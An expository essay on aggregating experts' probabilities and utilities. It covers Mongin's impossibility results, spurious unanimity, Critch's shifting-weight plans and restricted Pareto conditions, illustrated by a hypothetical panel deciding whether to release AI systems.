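We can use the die to see which shared beliefs this agreement excludes. If we replace it with a wheel that comes up with probability t, and q is the panel's own probability that the safeguards fail, then the panel's probability of E is q + (1 − q) × t. Rosa and Karim fall on opposite sides of one half whenever t lies between 2/7 and 4/9, so they both prefer a throughout that range. If the panel prefers outside testers, it must give E a probability above one half for every such t. This condition is strictest when t is close to 2/7, where it requires q to be at least 0.3. If the panel prefers the in-house team, the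 probability must be below one half for every such t, which requires q to be at most 0.1 when t is close to 4/9.

The value of q cannot lie strictly between 10 and 30 per cent. That excludes the linear pool's 20 per cent, the geometric pool's 17.9 per cent, and every other average that gives both members some weight.

Savage's theory doesn't need the die, because one of its axioms implies that people can divide any event they consider possible into smaller events in whatever proportion they like. Mongin points out that, as a result, if two people's beliefs differ at all, there is an event to which one gives a probability above one half and the other a probability below it. If they also rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for opposite reasons.

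### From no average to a dictator

The swap alone does not rule out a panel probability of failure that is more extreme than any member's, such as 35 per cent. We also need choices that only one member cares about to rule that out.

Rosa and Karim already have such choices. With their original utilities, Rosa is indifferent about releasing a system when its chance of failure is 25 per cent, and Karim is indifferent when it is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If both agree that a second system has a 25 per cent chance of failing, whatever happens with the first, Rosa doesn't care whether the company releases it, while Karim prefers holding it by 7.5 points.

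Suppose the panel can wait for a test of the first system's safeguards before deciding on the second system. One plan is to hold the second system if the first one's safeguards fail, and release it otherwise. Another is to spin a wheel that gives a 30 per cent chance of holding the second system and a 70 per cent chance of releasing it. Karim is indifferent between the plans because he thinks the first system's safeguards have a 30 per cent chance of failing, which makes both plans equally likely to hold the second system. Rosa is indifferent because she doesn't care about the second system. The panel must therefore be indifferent too, so either it gives the safeguards' failure a probability of exactly 30 per cent, as Karim does, or it doesn't care about the second system.

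The same reasoning applies to a third system, which has a 2/11 chance of failing. Karim is indifferent about releasing it, but Rosa would rather release it. The panel must therefore either adopt Rosa's 10 per cent probability that the first system fails or be indifferent about releasing the third.

The probability can't be both 30 and 10 per cent, so the panel must be indifferent about one of these systems, although one of its members cares and no other member objects. This violates the strong Pareto principle, and although the weak principle allows it, the panel then has a dictator. By Harsanyi's theorem, the panel's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so if the panel is indifferent on a matter that only Karim cares about, Karim's weight is zero and the panel's preferences are simply Rosa's.

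### Panels that escape

The theorems' independence conditions do real work, because without them some panels can satisfy everything. Since the panel's score must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, there must be weights a_i such that, for every state s and outcome c,

p(s) × u(c) = Σ_i a_i × p_i(s) × u_i(c)

where everyone's utility scale has its zero at the same outcome. If we hold c fixed, the panel's probabilities come out as a weighted combination of the members' probabilities. If we hold s fixed, its utilities come out as a weighted combination of theirs. The working-paper version of the theorem, Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, describes this double requirement as overdetermined. Respect for unanimity pushes the panel towards combining both beliefs and utilities, but the two combinations rarely fit together.

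Averaging with equal weights never contradicts a unanimous ranking for a panel of four that fills in Alice and Bob's cross table. The panel adds one colleague with Alice's utilities and Bob's belief, and another with Bob's utilities and Alice's belief. Every cell of the table is now a member's actual verdict, so the ex ante and ex post scores are both 1.55. The two methods also agree on every other choice, because members' beliefs are now independent of their utilities and all the covariances are zero. Mongin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the four members have only two beliefs and two sets of utilities between them.

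Two people with exactly opposite utilities can also avoid the conflict. If Bob's utility is minus Alice's, the right-hand side of the equation becomes (a_1 × p_1(s) − a_2 × p_2(s)) × u_1(c), which is one belief times one utility whenever the bracket is never negative and not always zero. But this subtracts one belief from the other instead of averaging them. If Alice thought a state had a 50 per cent chance and Bob thought 60 per cent, weights of 1 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob would give the panel a probability of 0.44 / 0.90, or about 49 per cent, which is further from Bob's estimate than Alice's is. A panel would probably struggle to defend that number to the company that hired it.

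### Letting the panel's utility depend on the state

Ex ante aggregation always respects unanimity. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because its score generally isn't one probability multiplied by one utility. Savage requires an outcome to have the same utility in every state. The panel's ex ante score doesn't meet this requirement, even when every member's own score does.

Suppose the company keeps its weights, and compare a field with few developers to a field with many. Alice prefers the small field by 7 points, and Bob prefers the large one by 7. Alice gives state s1 a probability of 0.2, and Bob gives it 0.7. In s1, choosing the small field over the large one therefore changes the panel's score by (0.2 × 7 − 0.7 × 7) / 2 = −1.75. In s2, it changes the score by (0.8 × 7 − 0.3 × 7) / 2 = +1.75. So the panel's score favors many developers in s1 and few in s2, although neither member's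 preference depends on the state. In each state, the score favors the option preferred by the member who thought that state more likely.

Economists have good reasons to let an individual's utility depend on the state of the world, which they call *state-dependent utility*. In the usual example, a person lives in one state and dies in another, and money is worth something different in each. Mongin examined whether allowing this would also let a panel avoid the conflict. If the utilities of the panel and its members may all vary freely with the state, any positively weighted sum of the members' expected utilities is an acceptable ranking and satisfies every version of the Pareto principle.

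If the panel's utilities can vary by state, its rankings no longer determine its probabilities. Suppose its score is the sum over states of p(s) × v_s(c), where v_s is its utility in state s. We can double the probability of one state, halve the utilities there, and rescale the other states' probabilities and utilities to match, without changing any ranking. Any set of positive probabilities therefore fits the panel's rankings equally well. A panel that aggregates ex ante can still tell a company what to do, but its ranking implies no particular chance that the safeguards will fail. Mongin concludes that this solution removes the paradox but also abandons Bayesianism.

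Mongin therefore tried a theory of intermediate strength from Karni, Schmeidler and Vind. It relies on asking people how they would rank the options if they held stated probabilities instead of their own. Their answers reveal their utilities in each state, and comparing those utilities with their actual rankings reveals their actual probabilities. Mongin doubts that everybody could make sense of the question.

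Even if they can, the impossibility returns in part. If the Pareto principle applies to the hypothetical rankings as well as the actual ones, then within any group of states where the members' utilities are independent, the panel must copy one member's relative probabilities. Mongin gives the example of two holidaymakers. In good weather, one cares only whether they climb or canoe, and the other cares only whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither cares about any of these choices. Their utilities are independent in the good-weather states but not in the bad-weather ones, so the pair must copy one person's relative probabilities only within the good-weather states.

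*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) reaches a similar conclusion for two people. Even with state-dependent utilities that observers can identify, a compromise that respects unanimity exists only under very restrictive conditions.

### Better forecasts bring more say over values

Ex ante aggregation has a second cost, which appears when the panel learns something before it acts. Suppose the panel will find out whether E is true, and plans in advance what to do in each case. The part of a plan's score that depends on what the panel does after E is

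Σ_i w_i × Σ_{s in E} p_i(s) × u_i(outcome in s) = Σ_i [ w_i × p_i(E) ] × EU_i(option given E)

because p_i(s) equals p_i(E) times the probability of s given E. After E, then, the best plan treats evaluator i as having a weight proportional to w_i × p_i(E). Weight moves towards whoever thought the evidence more likely. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the members in place of the hypotheses.

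Suppose Rosa and Karim start with equal weights, and the evidence is the result of a trial attack on the safeguards. Rosa gives the attack a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and Karim gives it 30 per cent. If it succeeds, their weights become 25 and 75 per cent. If it fails, they become about 56 and 44 per cent. If both regard repeated attacks as independent, three successes in a row reduce Rosa's weight to 1/28, or less than 4 per cent.

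This seems reasonable for probabilities alone, because a panel has good reason to trust the better forecaster more. A linear pool does the same thing when the panel updates it on new evidence. But ex ante aggregation applies the new weights to the utilities too. After one successful attack, the panel's average utility for a release that goes badly falls from −75 to −82.5, because Karim's −90 now counts three times as much as Rosa's −60. Karim's ability to predict attacks is no evidence that he is right about how bad a failure would be.

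If a panel keeps the weights fixed and updates only the beliefs, its plan may not be Pareto optimal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. He proves that every Pareto optimal plan for the machine maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each computed from that party's own beliefs, and that after each observation the weights must shift in proportion to how well each party predicted it.

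In his example, a robot must divide a cake between its two owners. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The first owner is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the second is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner when it sees red and to the second when it sees green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake equally gives them 20 each.

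No robot with fixed weights can match this. If the first owner's weight is below one third, the robot always gives the second owner the whole cake. Between one third and two thirds, it always cuts the cake in half. Above two thirds, it always gives the first owner the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot may choose between two of these divisions, but one owner still expects no more than 20. Every fixed-weight plan is therefore worse than the shifting one for at least one owner. When the weights can shift and start out equal, seeing red raises the first owner's weight to 0.9, so the robot gives that owner the whole cake.

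Critch interprets the shifting plan as a bet that the machine settles. Each owner gives up influence in the case they consider unlikely in return for more influence in the case they expect. He also interprets the plan as one a single person would choose if they believed that a hidden coin had settled both whose beliefs describe the world and whose utilities ought to count. Each observation is then evidence about how the coin landed. Critch accepts that the coin is a fiction and that people usually regard mixing facts and values this way as a mistake.

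The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption Critch calls critical. If one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't, the other should want to learn it before betting. Critch also leaves open how to stop parties from misreporting their beliefs to gain influence. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) is the later conference version, which again presents the result as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem to sequences of decisions.

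The bet makes more sense for the cake than for a safety panel. The owners each want cake for themselves, so each can reasonably give up some cake in one case to get more in another. But Rosa's utilities represent her judgement of how bad a failure would be for everybody. She may not think that judgement should count for less because an attack succeeded, even if she would have accepted the bet beforehand.

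### Evaluators without exact probabilities

So far, every evaluator has assigned an exact probability to every state. Real evaluators may be able to give only a range, and ranges seem like they should make agreement easier, because two ranges can overlap where two numbers would differ.

One standard model, due to Truman Bewley, gives each evaluator a set of probabilities. The evaluator ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set, so some pairs of options may go unranked. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that, for such evaluators, the Pareto principle again requires the panel's utility to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. It also requires the panel's set of probabilities to lie inside the set of every member with positive weight. If Rosa's range for failure is 5 to 15 per cent and Karim's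 is 12 to 35 per cent, the panel can use 12 to 15 per cent and give both of them positive weight. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one member must get a weight of zero.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, a paper first circulated in August 2025, shows that an overlap is no longer enough once evaluators find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, each evaluator assigns a penalty c(p) to every probability distribution p. The penalty is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. The evaluator ranks f at least as high as g if, for every p,

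Σ_s p(s) × u(f in s) + c(p) ≥ Σ_s p(s) × u(g in s)

A large penalty makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so implausible distributions rarely prevent a ranking. Suppose Rosa thinks a 10 per cent chance of failure is most plausible, and her penalty grows by one point for every percentage point away from that. At a 35 per cent chance of failure, releasing is worth 8 less than holding, but the penalty is 25, so this possibility doesn't prevent her from ranking release higher. It would if she had Bewley preferences with a range of 5 to 35 per cent.

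Nakamura proves that the panel's most plausible distributions must also be most plausible for every member with positive weight. Unless all the members share at least one most plausible distribution, the panel has to give someone zero weight. Rosa and Karim could both take everything from 5 to 35 per cent seriously, but if she finds only 10 per cent most plausible and he finds only 11 per cent most plausible, one of them gets zero weight. The theorem assumes that for each member there is a pair of outcomes that only that member cares about. The proof uses that pair to build a choice, much as the second and third systems did for Rosa and Karim.

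The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. Nakamura gives an example with two people and two states in which the panel satisfies the theorem's conditions and still contradicts a unanimous ranking. The preferences in this model can also be intransitive, which many people would find hard to accept in a panel's recommendation. If we require the panel's ranking to be transitive, it becomes a Bewley ranking, and the condition is then also sufficient.

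### How often the conflict arises

These theorems prove that conflicts exist, but they don't show how often a real panel will meet one. Savage's theory requires a ranking of every conceivable way of attaching outcomes to states, including the plan in which a die roll and a safeguard failure together determine who tests the next system. Mongin's infinitely many agreements for opposite reasons involve options from that enormous set, whereas a safety panel usually chooses from a short list. The conflict can still arise with a short list, as it did when Alice and Bob had only two options.

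A panel with a fixed list of options can check whether averaging reverses any ranking its members all share. Ten options make 45 pairs, and only the pairs that all members rank the same way can produce a reversal. Finding out how common reversals are across many panels would require each member's probabilities and utilities, which voting records don't contain.

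## Does unanimity count when the reasons conflict?

Given the theorems, a panel that wants one belief and one utility will sometimes have to override a ranking that all its members share. How much it loses by doing so depends on whether agreement like Alice and Bob's deserves respect. Mongin thought it didn't. In a paper written in 1997 and first published in a journal in 2015, he called it *spurious unanimity*, meaning agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs and utilities.

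### Mongin's argument

The argument concerns an observer who has to rank the options on a group's behalf. For a safety panel, that could be the chair or the company that asked for advice. There are three premises:

1. The observer needs a reason to rank the option everyone prefers above the other one.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer's reasons can come only from the individuals' preferences and from their reasons for holding them.

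Many economists would reject the second premise because they think only preferences count. Mongin's defence starts with tastes. If someone prefers reading to exercise, it doesn't follow that she should read instead of exercising, or that the public should spend more on libraries. Neither conclusion follows just because everyone shares her taste. Preferences can also conflict with welfare, as when a smoker prefers to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him. If an option would make everyone better off, the observer would have a reason to choose it, but the reason would be their welfare, not their preference.

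The third premise keeps observers from adding values or opinions of their own. Mongin thinks every version of the Pareto principle needs this premise, because the principle bases the group's ranking only on its members' judgements.

If preferences aren't reasons and the observer can't supply reasons of its own, only the individuals' reasons remain. The observer can adopt them when everyone shares them, but when they conflict, it needs a rule for deciding between them, and the third premise doesn't provide one. Mongin concludes that the observer has no obligation to accept either the shared ranking or its opposite.

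Mongin's example is a bridge between two countries. L is poor but peaceful, with old crafts and simple farming that does little damage to the land. Its neighbour T has grown rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in many goods, people and techniques from T, and hopes these will replace a way of life it considers backward. The other group loves the old ways and expects them to survive, because it thinks L is too small to interest T's businesses. It wants the bridge because it expects life to become slightly more convenient. So everyone in L wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it as soon as they agree. Mongin says the organisation should not base its case for funding on their agreement.

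Mongin's view still allows the people of L a say over their own country, because he treats democratic authority as a separate matter. A referendum could authorise the bridge whatever the voters' reasons were, but it would not show that building the bridge is better than not building it. Most safety panels only advise, so their agreement matters to the client mainly as a sign of which option is better. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity can't give that kind of support.

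Unanimity can be *spurious* even when everyone is rational. Both groups in L can state their reasons, and each chooses correctly given its own belief and utility. Mongin concedes that the label depends on what we count as a reason. Expected utility theory counts only probabilities and utilities as reasons, and a different account might show that the two groups agree in their reasons too.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the argument to the choice of a voting rule. Some voters want to pass an amendment and believe that more than two-thirds of the electorate is on their side. The others want to defeat it and believe the same about their own side. Everyone supports a proposal to require a two-thirds majority for amendments because everyone expects to win under it, even though at least one side is wrong about the electorate.

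Mongin's conclusion is hard to act on because a company must either release a system or hold it back. If the panel's agreement gives no reason either way, the result may depend on which option the company treats as the default. Alice and Bob's agreement wouldn't give a company that holds systems back by default a good reason to release one, or a company that releases them by default a good reason to hold one back.

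### Conflicting reasons without conflicting beliefs

Mongin thought the problem could arise even when nobody is uncertain. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the end of tradition but regret the comfort, because they expect people who are better off to demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists welcome the comfort and regret the loss of tradition. Both groups support the bridge because each cares more about the effect it likes. Mongin argues that an observer who also supports it must have sided with one group's reasons, so the unanimity contributed nothing to the observer's judgment.

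Suppose the cynics value the end of tradition at +3 and the comfort at −1, and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and +3. The bridge is worth 2 to each group. If the observer averages the two groups' values for each effect, each effect is worth +1 and the bridge is again worth 2. Averaging can't reverse the ranking here because the two effects are added, whereas probabilities and utilities are multiplied. So Mongin's objection applies even to panels whose pooled score agrees with every member's verdict.

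People with opposed aims often support the same policy. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl mentions Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both think a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion is better than no plan. If both would be happier with the plan, and every way of averaging their values favours it, it's not clear what more an observer should want.

Even evaluators who consider the same range of probabilities can agree for conflicting reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example with two politicians who share a set of beliefs. Caution can produce this kind of agreement. Suppose two evaluators both think the probability of a state lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and both judge each option by the least favourable probability in that range. A risky option is worth 1 to the first evaluator if the state occurs and 0 if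 it doesn't, and these values are reversed for the second. The first uses a probability of 0.2 for the state and the second uses 0.8, so each values the option at 0.2. Both therefore prefer a safe option worth 0.3 to each of them, although the risky one would give them an average of 0.5 whether or not the state occurred.

### The duel

In the duel that Gilboa and colleagues describe, each man counts a win as 1 and a loss as −5, so he fights only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83 per cent. Each man puts his own chance at 85 per cent, so both fight. If either man adopted his opponent's belief, he would put his chance at 15 per cent and his expected utility from fighting would be −4.1.

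The two men's chances of winning should add up to 100 per cent, but their estimates add up to 170, so even someone who knows nothing about duelling can tell that at least one of them is overconfident. Their agreement would also end if either man's confidence fell by two percentage points.

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the two men's shared preference for fighting to justify the duel. Society might still allow or forbid the duel for other reasons. It might allow it because it lets adults risk their own lives, or forbid it because of the harm to their families.

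### Raiffa's average and the objections to it

When averaging contradicts a ranking that all the experts share, Mongin would leave the panel's client free to choose either option. Howard Raiffa went further and would have the client follow the averages. Raiffa's position needs a separate defence from Mongin's, because averaging is itself a rule for deciding between conflicting reasons, and the third premise of Mongin's argument excludes such rules.

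One objection is that people might, as Metschl points out, insist on a unanimous choice even when they know it comes from radically different beliefs and values. Suppose Alice and Bob have read each other's reports. Alice still thinks a release will probably entrench the leading company, and Bob still thinks it will probably open up the field. If the client tells them that holding is better at a probability of 0.45, both can reply that 0.45 is wrong. More discussion does not always help. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that differences in belief need not come from differences in information, and that someone may keep a belief even after learning what everyone else believes.

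This shows that the client can't expect the panel to approve of being overruled. The panel could still be wrong, since the duellists could stand by their agreement just as firmly.

Another objection is that nobody may hold the pooled belief. If Alice's model of the industry implies a probability of 0.2 and Bob's implies 0.7, neither model supports 0.45, and it may seem odd to act on a number that both experts reject. But a client who can't tell which model is better, and gives each an even chance of being right, should put the probability at 0.45. The pooled belief can therefore be reasonable for the client even though it would be unreasonable for Alice or Bob to adopt it.

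Metschl also doubts that the duel and the expert panel are alike. Society can form its own view of a duel, whereas Raiffa's client has no opinion apart from those of the experts, and so has more difficulty setting aside a unanimous recommendation. A client like the insurer in Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* has even more difficulty. It doesn't know how to elicit the experts' probabilities and sees only how they rank the options, so it can't tell whether their agreement is spurious.

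A decision maker who sees the reasons behind a unanimous verdict may start to doubt the experts. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision maker whose experts all value a risky option at 100 but hold very different beliefs. She questions the consensus because of these differences and picks a safe option instead. The paper concludes that respecting unanimity is more plausible when the decision maker is confident that the experts are credible.

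How much weight the client should give to the agreement also depends on whether the same person is likely to be right about both facts and values. Suppose the client thinks that either Alice's belief or Bob's is right, with equal probability, and thinks the same about their utilities. Let r be the probability that the person with the right belief also has the right utilities. The amount by which holding beats release is then

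r × (−1.7) + (1 − r) × 4.8

where −1.7 is the average of Alice's and Bob's own verdicts in the cross table, and 4.8 is the average of the two cells that combine one person's utilities with the other's belief. If r is 0.5, being right about the facts has nothing to do with being right about values. Holding then leads by 1.55, which is Raiffa's answer. If r is above about 0.74, release is better. If r is 1, one of the two is right about everything, and the client can release without knowing who it is. Critch's hidden coin, which settled whose beliefs and whose utilities were correct in a single toss, made the same assumption.

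For a safety panel, 0.5 seems a better starting point than 1. Being good at predicting how rival companies will react doesn't make someone a better judge of how bad a concentrated industry would be. That supports Raiffa, at least for clients who accept that a set of utilities can be right or wrong and who have put the evaluators' utilities on a common scale.

### Shared self-interest and shared responsibility

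Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that the force of unanimity depends on the group's relation to the decision. He imagines two investors who will split the profits of a project equally. The project succeeds only if two independent events both happen. It returns ten times their money if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, so it is worth backing only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

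| | First event | Second event | Success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 90% | 10% | 9% | don't invest |
| Second investor | 10% | 90% | 9% | don't invest |
| Average for each event | 50% | 50% | 25% | invest |

The investors want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. A linear pool of their probabilities for success would stay at 9 per cent. The reversal happens because the group averages the probabilities of the two events separately and then multiplies the averages. Nehring also studies a related paradox about majority votes that arises in much the same way.

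He assumes that the investors have finished their discussion and know each other's estimates, and he thinks that in that case they should not invest. Anyone who insists on 25 per cent is telling both investors to hold a belief that they have considered and rejected, which is a form of paternalism. Nehring gives two arguments against this paternalism. The *pluralist* argument is that rational people can disagree, so the investors' disagreement doesn't prove that either has reasoned badly. The *liberal* argument is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. Nehring calls such cases *shared self-interest* and considers the argument for respecting unanimity strong in them.

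The liberal defence also applies to the duel, because the two men mainly risk their own lives, and to the bridge, because the people of L will have to live with it. Both examples may therefore understate how much unanimity can matter to those who share it. They are less useful as models of a group that decides for somebody else.

Nehring's example of such a group is two trustees managing a fund for an under-age heir. They face the same investment with the same estimates, but have no legitimate stake of their own. He calls this *shared responsibility*. The trustees' preferences carry no weight in themselves, and their estimates matter only as information for the decision. The liberal defence fails because trustees have no right to make mistakes with the heir's money. The pluralist defence also fails, though less obviously, because the 25 per cent is now the group's summary of its members'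 estimates for this decision, and neither trustee has to believe it.

Both trustees still put the chance of success at 9 per cent. Nehring argues that a group can disregard agreement about a probability, as well as agreement about a choice, when the two events are independent, because the trustees' estimates for each event then contain everything they know about the project. In another pair, one trustee might put both events at 90 per cent and the other might put both at 10 per cent. The average for each event would again be 50 per cent, but these trustees would put the chance of success at 81 per cent and 1 per cent, so they would disagree about whether to invest. The two pairs give the same estimates for each event and differ only in which trustee gives which. Nehring argues that this difference should not affect the group's decision, so the first pair's agreement on 9 per cent should carry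 no extra weight.

Nehring admits that the result is close to a paradox. A single trustee who puts the chance of success at 9 per cent should decline the investment, but if a second trustee joins and also arrives at 9 per cent, the two should invest. The first trustee already knows the second's estimates and has kept his own, so new evidence about the event he considered unlikely does not explain the change. Nehring's explanation is that a group with a joint responsibility becomes an agent distinct from its members. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to side with the two trustees.

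### Which kind of group is a safety panel?

If a company releases a dangerous system, most of the harm will fall on people outside the panel, such as the system's users and the public, so the evaluators resemble trustees more than investors. A right to make one's own mistakes doesn't cover mistakes that harm other people, so the liberal defence doesn't apply to the panel's agreement.

Nehring's closest example is a committee of the US drug regulator that must decide whether a new drug is safe, effective and ethical. He expects most readers to find the Pareto principle more appealing there than in a court, and more appealing still if the whole population made the decision. He leaves open how to treat groups that have both a responsibility and a legitimate interest of their own. Many safety panels could be groups of this kind. An evaluator who works for the company may gain from a release,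 while a representative of its users speaks for people who would bear the risk. If everyone at risk had a representative and all the representatives agreed, their agreement would look more like consent, and the liberal defence would regain some force.

Trustees also have a clearer goal than most safety panels. Both of Nehring's trustees want to increase the heir's wealth, whereas Alice and Bob disagree about what the panel should aim for. *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* assumes that experts who act as disinterested consultants disagree only about the probable outcomes of each action. On that assumption, Alice and Bob's different utilities must reflect further factual disagreements.

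Alice's utilities depend partly on her factual beliefs. She wants few developers because she thinks a small field is easier to oversee. Mongin reports a similar criticism from several philosophers, who argue that the outcomes in a decision model are never final because each one leads to further uncertain consequences. Suppose that Alice and Bob both care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and that their utilities are chances out of ten of avoiding one. When Alice gives 6 to a release that entrenches the leader, she means that the world would then have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

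| Chance of avoiding a catastrophe | Hold | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 44% | 50% |
| Bob | 41% | 69% |
| Average of their overall estimates | 42.5% | 59.5% |
| Average for each question, then combined | 60% | 44.5% |

These are the figures from the original example multiplied by ten, but the panel members now share a goal and disagree only about the facts. Averaging Alice's and Bob's overall estimates favours release, which is also what each of them favours. But the result favours holding if we instead average their answers to two separate questions: how rivals will respond, and how safe each kind of industry would be.

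Alice and Bob are in the position of Nehring's trustees, so the case for overriding them is strongest if the two questions are independent. The questions may well be independent, since the first is mostly about business strategy and the second mostly about oversight and power. But Bob may expect many new developers to enter the field, and also expect them to make it safer, because he thinks highly of small research groups. Both of his answers would then depend on a single judgement, and the client should ask whether that judgement is right before averaging either answer with Alice's.

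## Rules that respect only some unanimous rankings

Economists and philosophers have proposed narrower versions of the Pareto principle, which apply only when an agreement passes some test. Each version is meant to exclude agreements like the one between Alice and Bob, who both want to release a model because they expect opposite results from it. The tests differ in which agreements they keep and in how much they leave for the panel to decide.

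### Options whose probabilities everyone accepts

In the paper that contains the duel, Gilboa and colleagues limit the principle to *lotteries*, options where all the evaluators agree on the probability of each outcome, such as a prize that depends on a fair die. Their *restricted Pareto condition* requires the panel to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every evaluator is.

They prove that a panel meets this condition exactly when its belief is a linear combination of the members' beliefs, with coefficients that add up to one, and its utility is a linear combination of their utilities. The utility result is Harsanyi's theorem again, because he too studied lotteries. The belief result is more surprising, since the condition covers only options on which the members' beliefs agree.

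A coin toss helps to explain it. Suppose each member thinks that events E and F are equally likely, although one puts both at 20 per cent and another at 70. Let G be the event that a fair coin, independent of E and F, lands heads and E happens, or lands tails and F doesn't. A member who gives E and F the probability p gives G a probability of p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half whatever p is. So every member is indifferent between winning a prize if G happens and winning it if G doesn't. Both options are lotteries, so the panel must be indifferent too. It must therefore give G a probability of one half, which is possible only if it also considers E and F equally likely.

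The panel's probability for an event thus depends only on the probabilities the members give it. We can use more coin tosses to show that the dependence is linear. Suppose we bet on E if the coin lands heads and on some other event if it lands tails. Each member's probability of our winning is then halfway between the probabilities that member gives the two events, and the same is true for the panel.

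The condition doesn't apply to Alice and Bob's agreement to release, so a panel that gives them equal weights can meet it and still decide to hold. But the theorem doesn't require equal weights, and a panel that gave Alice all the weight on both beliefs and utilities would also meet the condition but would decide to release.

The weights can be negative. Rosa puts the chance that their system's safeguards fail at 10 per cent, and Karim puts it at 30 per cent. With a weight of −0.5 for Rosa and 1.5 for Karim, the panel's probability would be 40 per cent, which is higher than either member's. Gilboa and colleagues note that further conditions, already used by Harsanyi and Mongin, make all the weights positive. The panel still has to choose how large each weight is. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* points out that a panel with at least as many members as there are outcomes can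 usually write any utility function as a linear combination of its members' utilities, so the theorem may not restrict the panel's utilities at all.

The agreements that the condition does cover also pose a problem. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) consider people who assign the same probability to an event only because each lacks information that another has. They call this *complementary ignorance*, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato.

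Their example can be adapted to two people. Suppose a fault in one of three components has caused an incident, and Rosa and Karim both want only to repair it. At first, they think the filter and the monitor are equally likely to be at fault, and each three times as likely as the access controls. Rosa's logs then clear the monitor, so she puts the filter at 75 per cent and the access controls at 25. Karim's logs clear the filter, so he puts the monitor at 75 per cent and the access controls at 25. One plan repairs both the filter and the monitor, and the other repairs the access controls. Both members give the first plan a 75 per cent chance of success and the second a 25 per cent chance, so both plans are lotteries, and both members prefer the first. If the condition covers shared preferences as well as shared indifference, the panel must choose the first plan, even though the two sets of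 logs together prove that the fault is in the access controls.

### Agreement under every member's belief

Isaac Levi's test allows beliefs to differ and has everyone try out the others' beliefs. A shared ranking passes if all the entries in the cross table favour the same option. Under what Metschl calls robust Pareto unanimity, the panel must follow any shared ranking that passes. Alice and Bob's agreement fails because each would prefer holding if they adopted the other's belief.

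Averaging cannot overturn an agreement that passes. With a linear pool, the panel's score is a weighted average of the table's entries, so if they all favour release, the panel will too, whatever weights it chooses for beliefs and utilities. The panel can therefore choose those weights on other grounds.

Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, show that a similar condition, *belief-proof Pareto*, can also justify the averaging. It restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and they prove that it is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, with no negative weights. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, the condition protects agreements that survive when people imagine exchanging beliefs. On that reading, it requires a panel to respect only those unanimous rankings that pass Levi's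 test.

This condition leads to averages because it is stronger than the restricted one. Exchanging beliefs changes nobody's expected utility from a lottery, so any agreement about two lotteries survives the exchange. A panel that meets the belief-proof condition therefore meets the restricted condition too, and its belief and utility must be linear combinations of the members'. The belief-proof condition also rules out the 40 per cent that negative weights could give Rosa and Karim. Suppose they both prefer one outcome to another. One bet pays the better outcome if the safeguards fail, and a second pays it with a 35 per cent chance. Both members prefer the second bet under either member's belief, but a panel that puts failure at 40 per cent would prefer the first.

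But Levi's test can be too strict. Suppose two other evaluators, Clara and Deniz, face the same choice about releasing a model. Clara wants few developers, as Alice does, and Deniz wants many, as Bob does.

| | s1: release spreads development | s2: release entrenches the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's utility of holding | 4 | 0 |
| Clara's utility of release | 0 | 6 |
| Deniz's utility of holding | 0 | 5 |
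| Deniz's utility of release | 5 | 0 |

Clara prefers release when the probability of s1 is below 0.6, and Deniz prefers it when the probability is above 0.5. If Clara puts it at 0.55 and Deniz at 0.58, each would still prefer release under the other's belief, so their agreement passes. If Deniz then raises his probability to 0.95, his preference for release grows from 0.8 points to 4.5, but the agreement fails because Clara would prefer to hold if she shared his new belief. So a member can make an agreement fail by becoming more confident in the option that everybody already supports.

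Adding members can do the same, because each newcomer brings another belief for everyone to try. A large panel with varied opinions may therefore have few or no agreements that pass. Metschl notes that the panel would then rely on a combination of its members' utilities, as under the restricted condition. He also thinks the exercise makes more sense for the person who has to decide than for the members, who may see no point in reasoning from a belief they are convinced is false.

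### Agreement under some shared belief

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that is easier to pass. Everyone affected by the choice must strictly prefer option f to option g on their own belief. There must also be at least one belief under which all of them would prefer f. Nobody has to hold that belief, and it need not lie between the beliefs people do hold.

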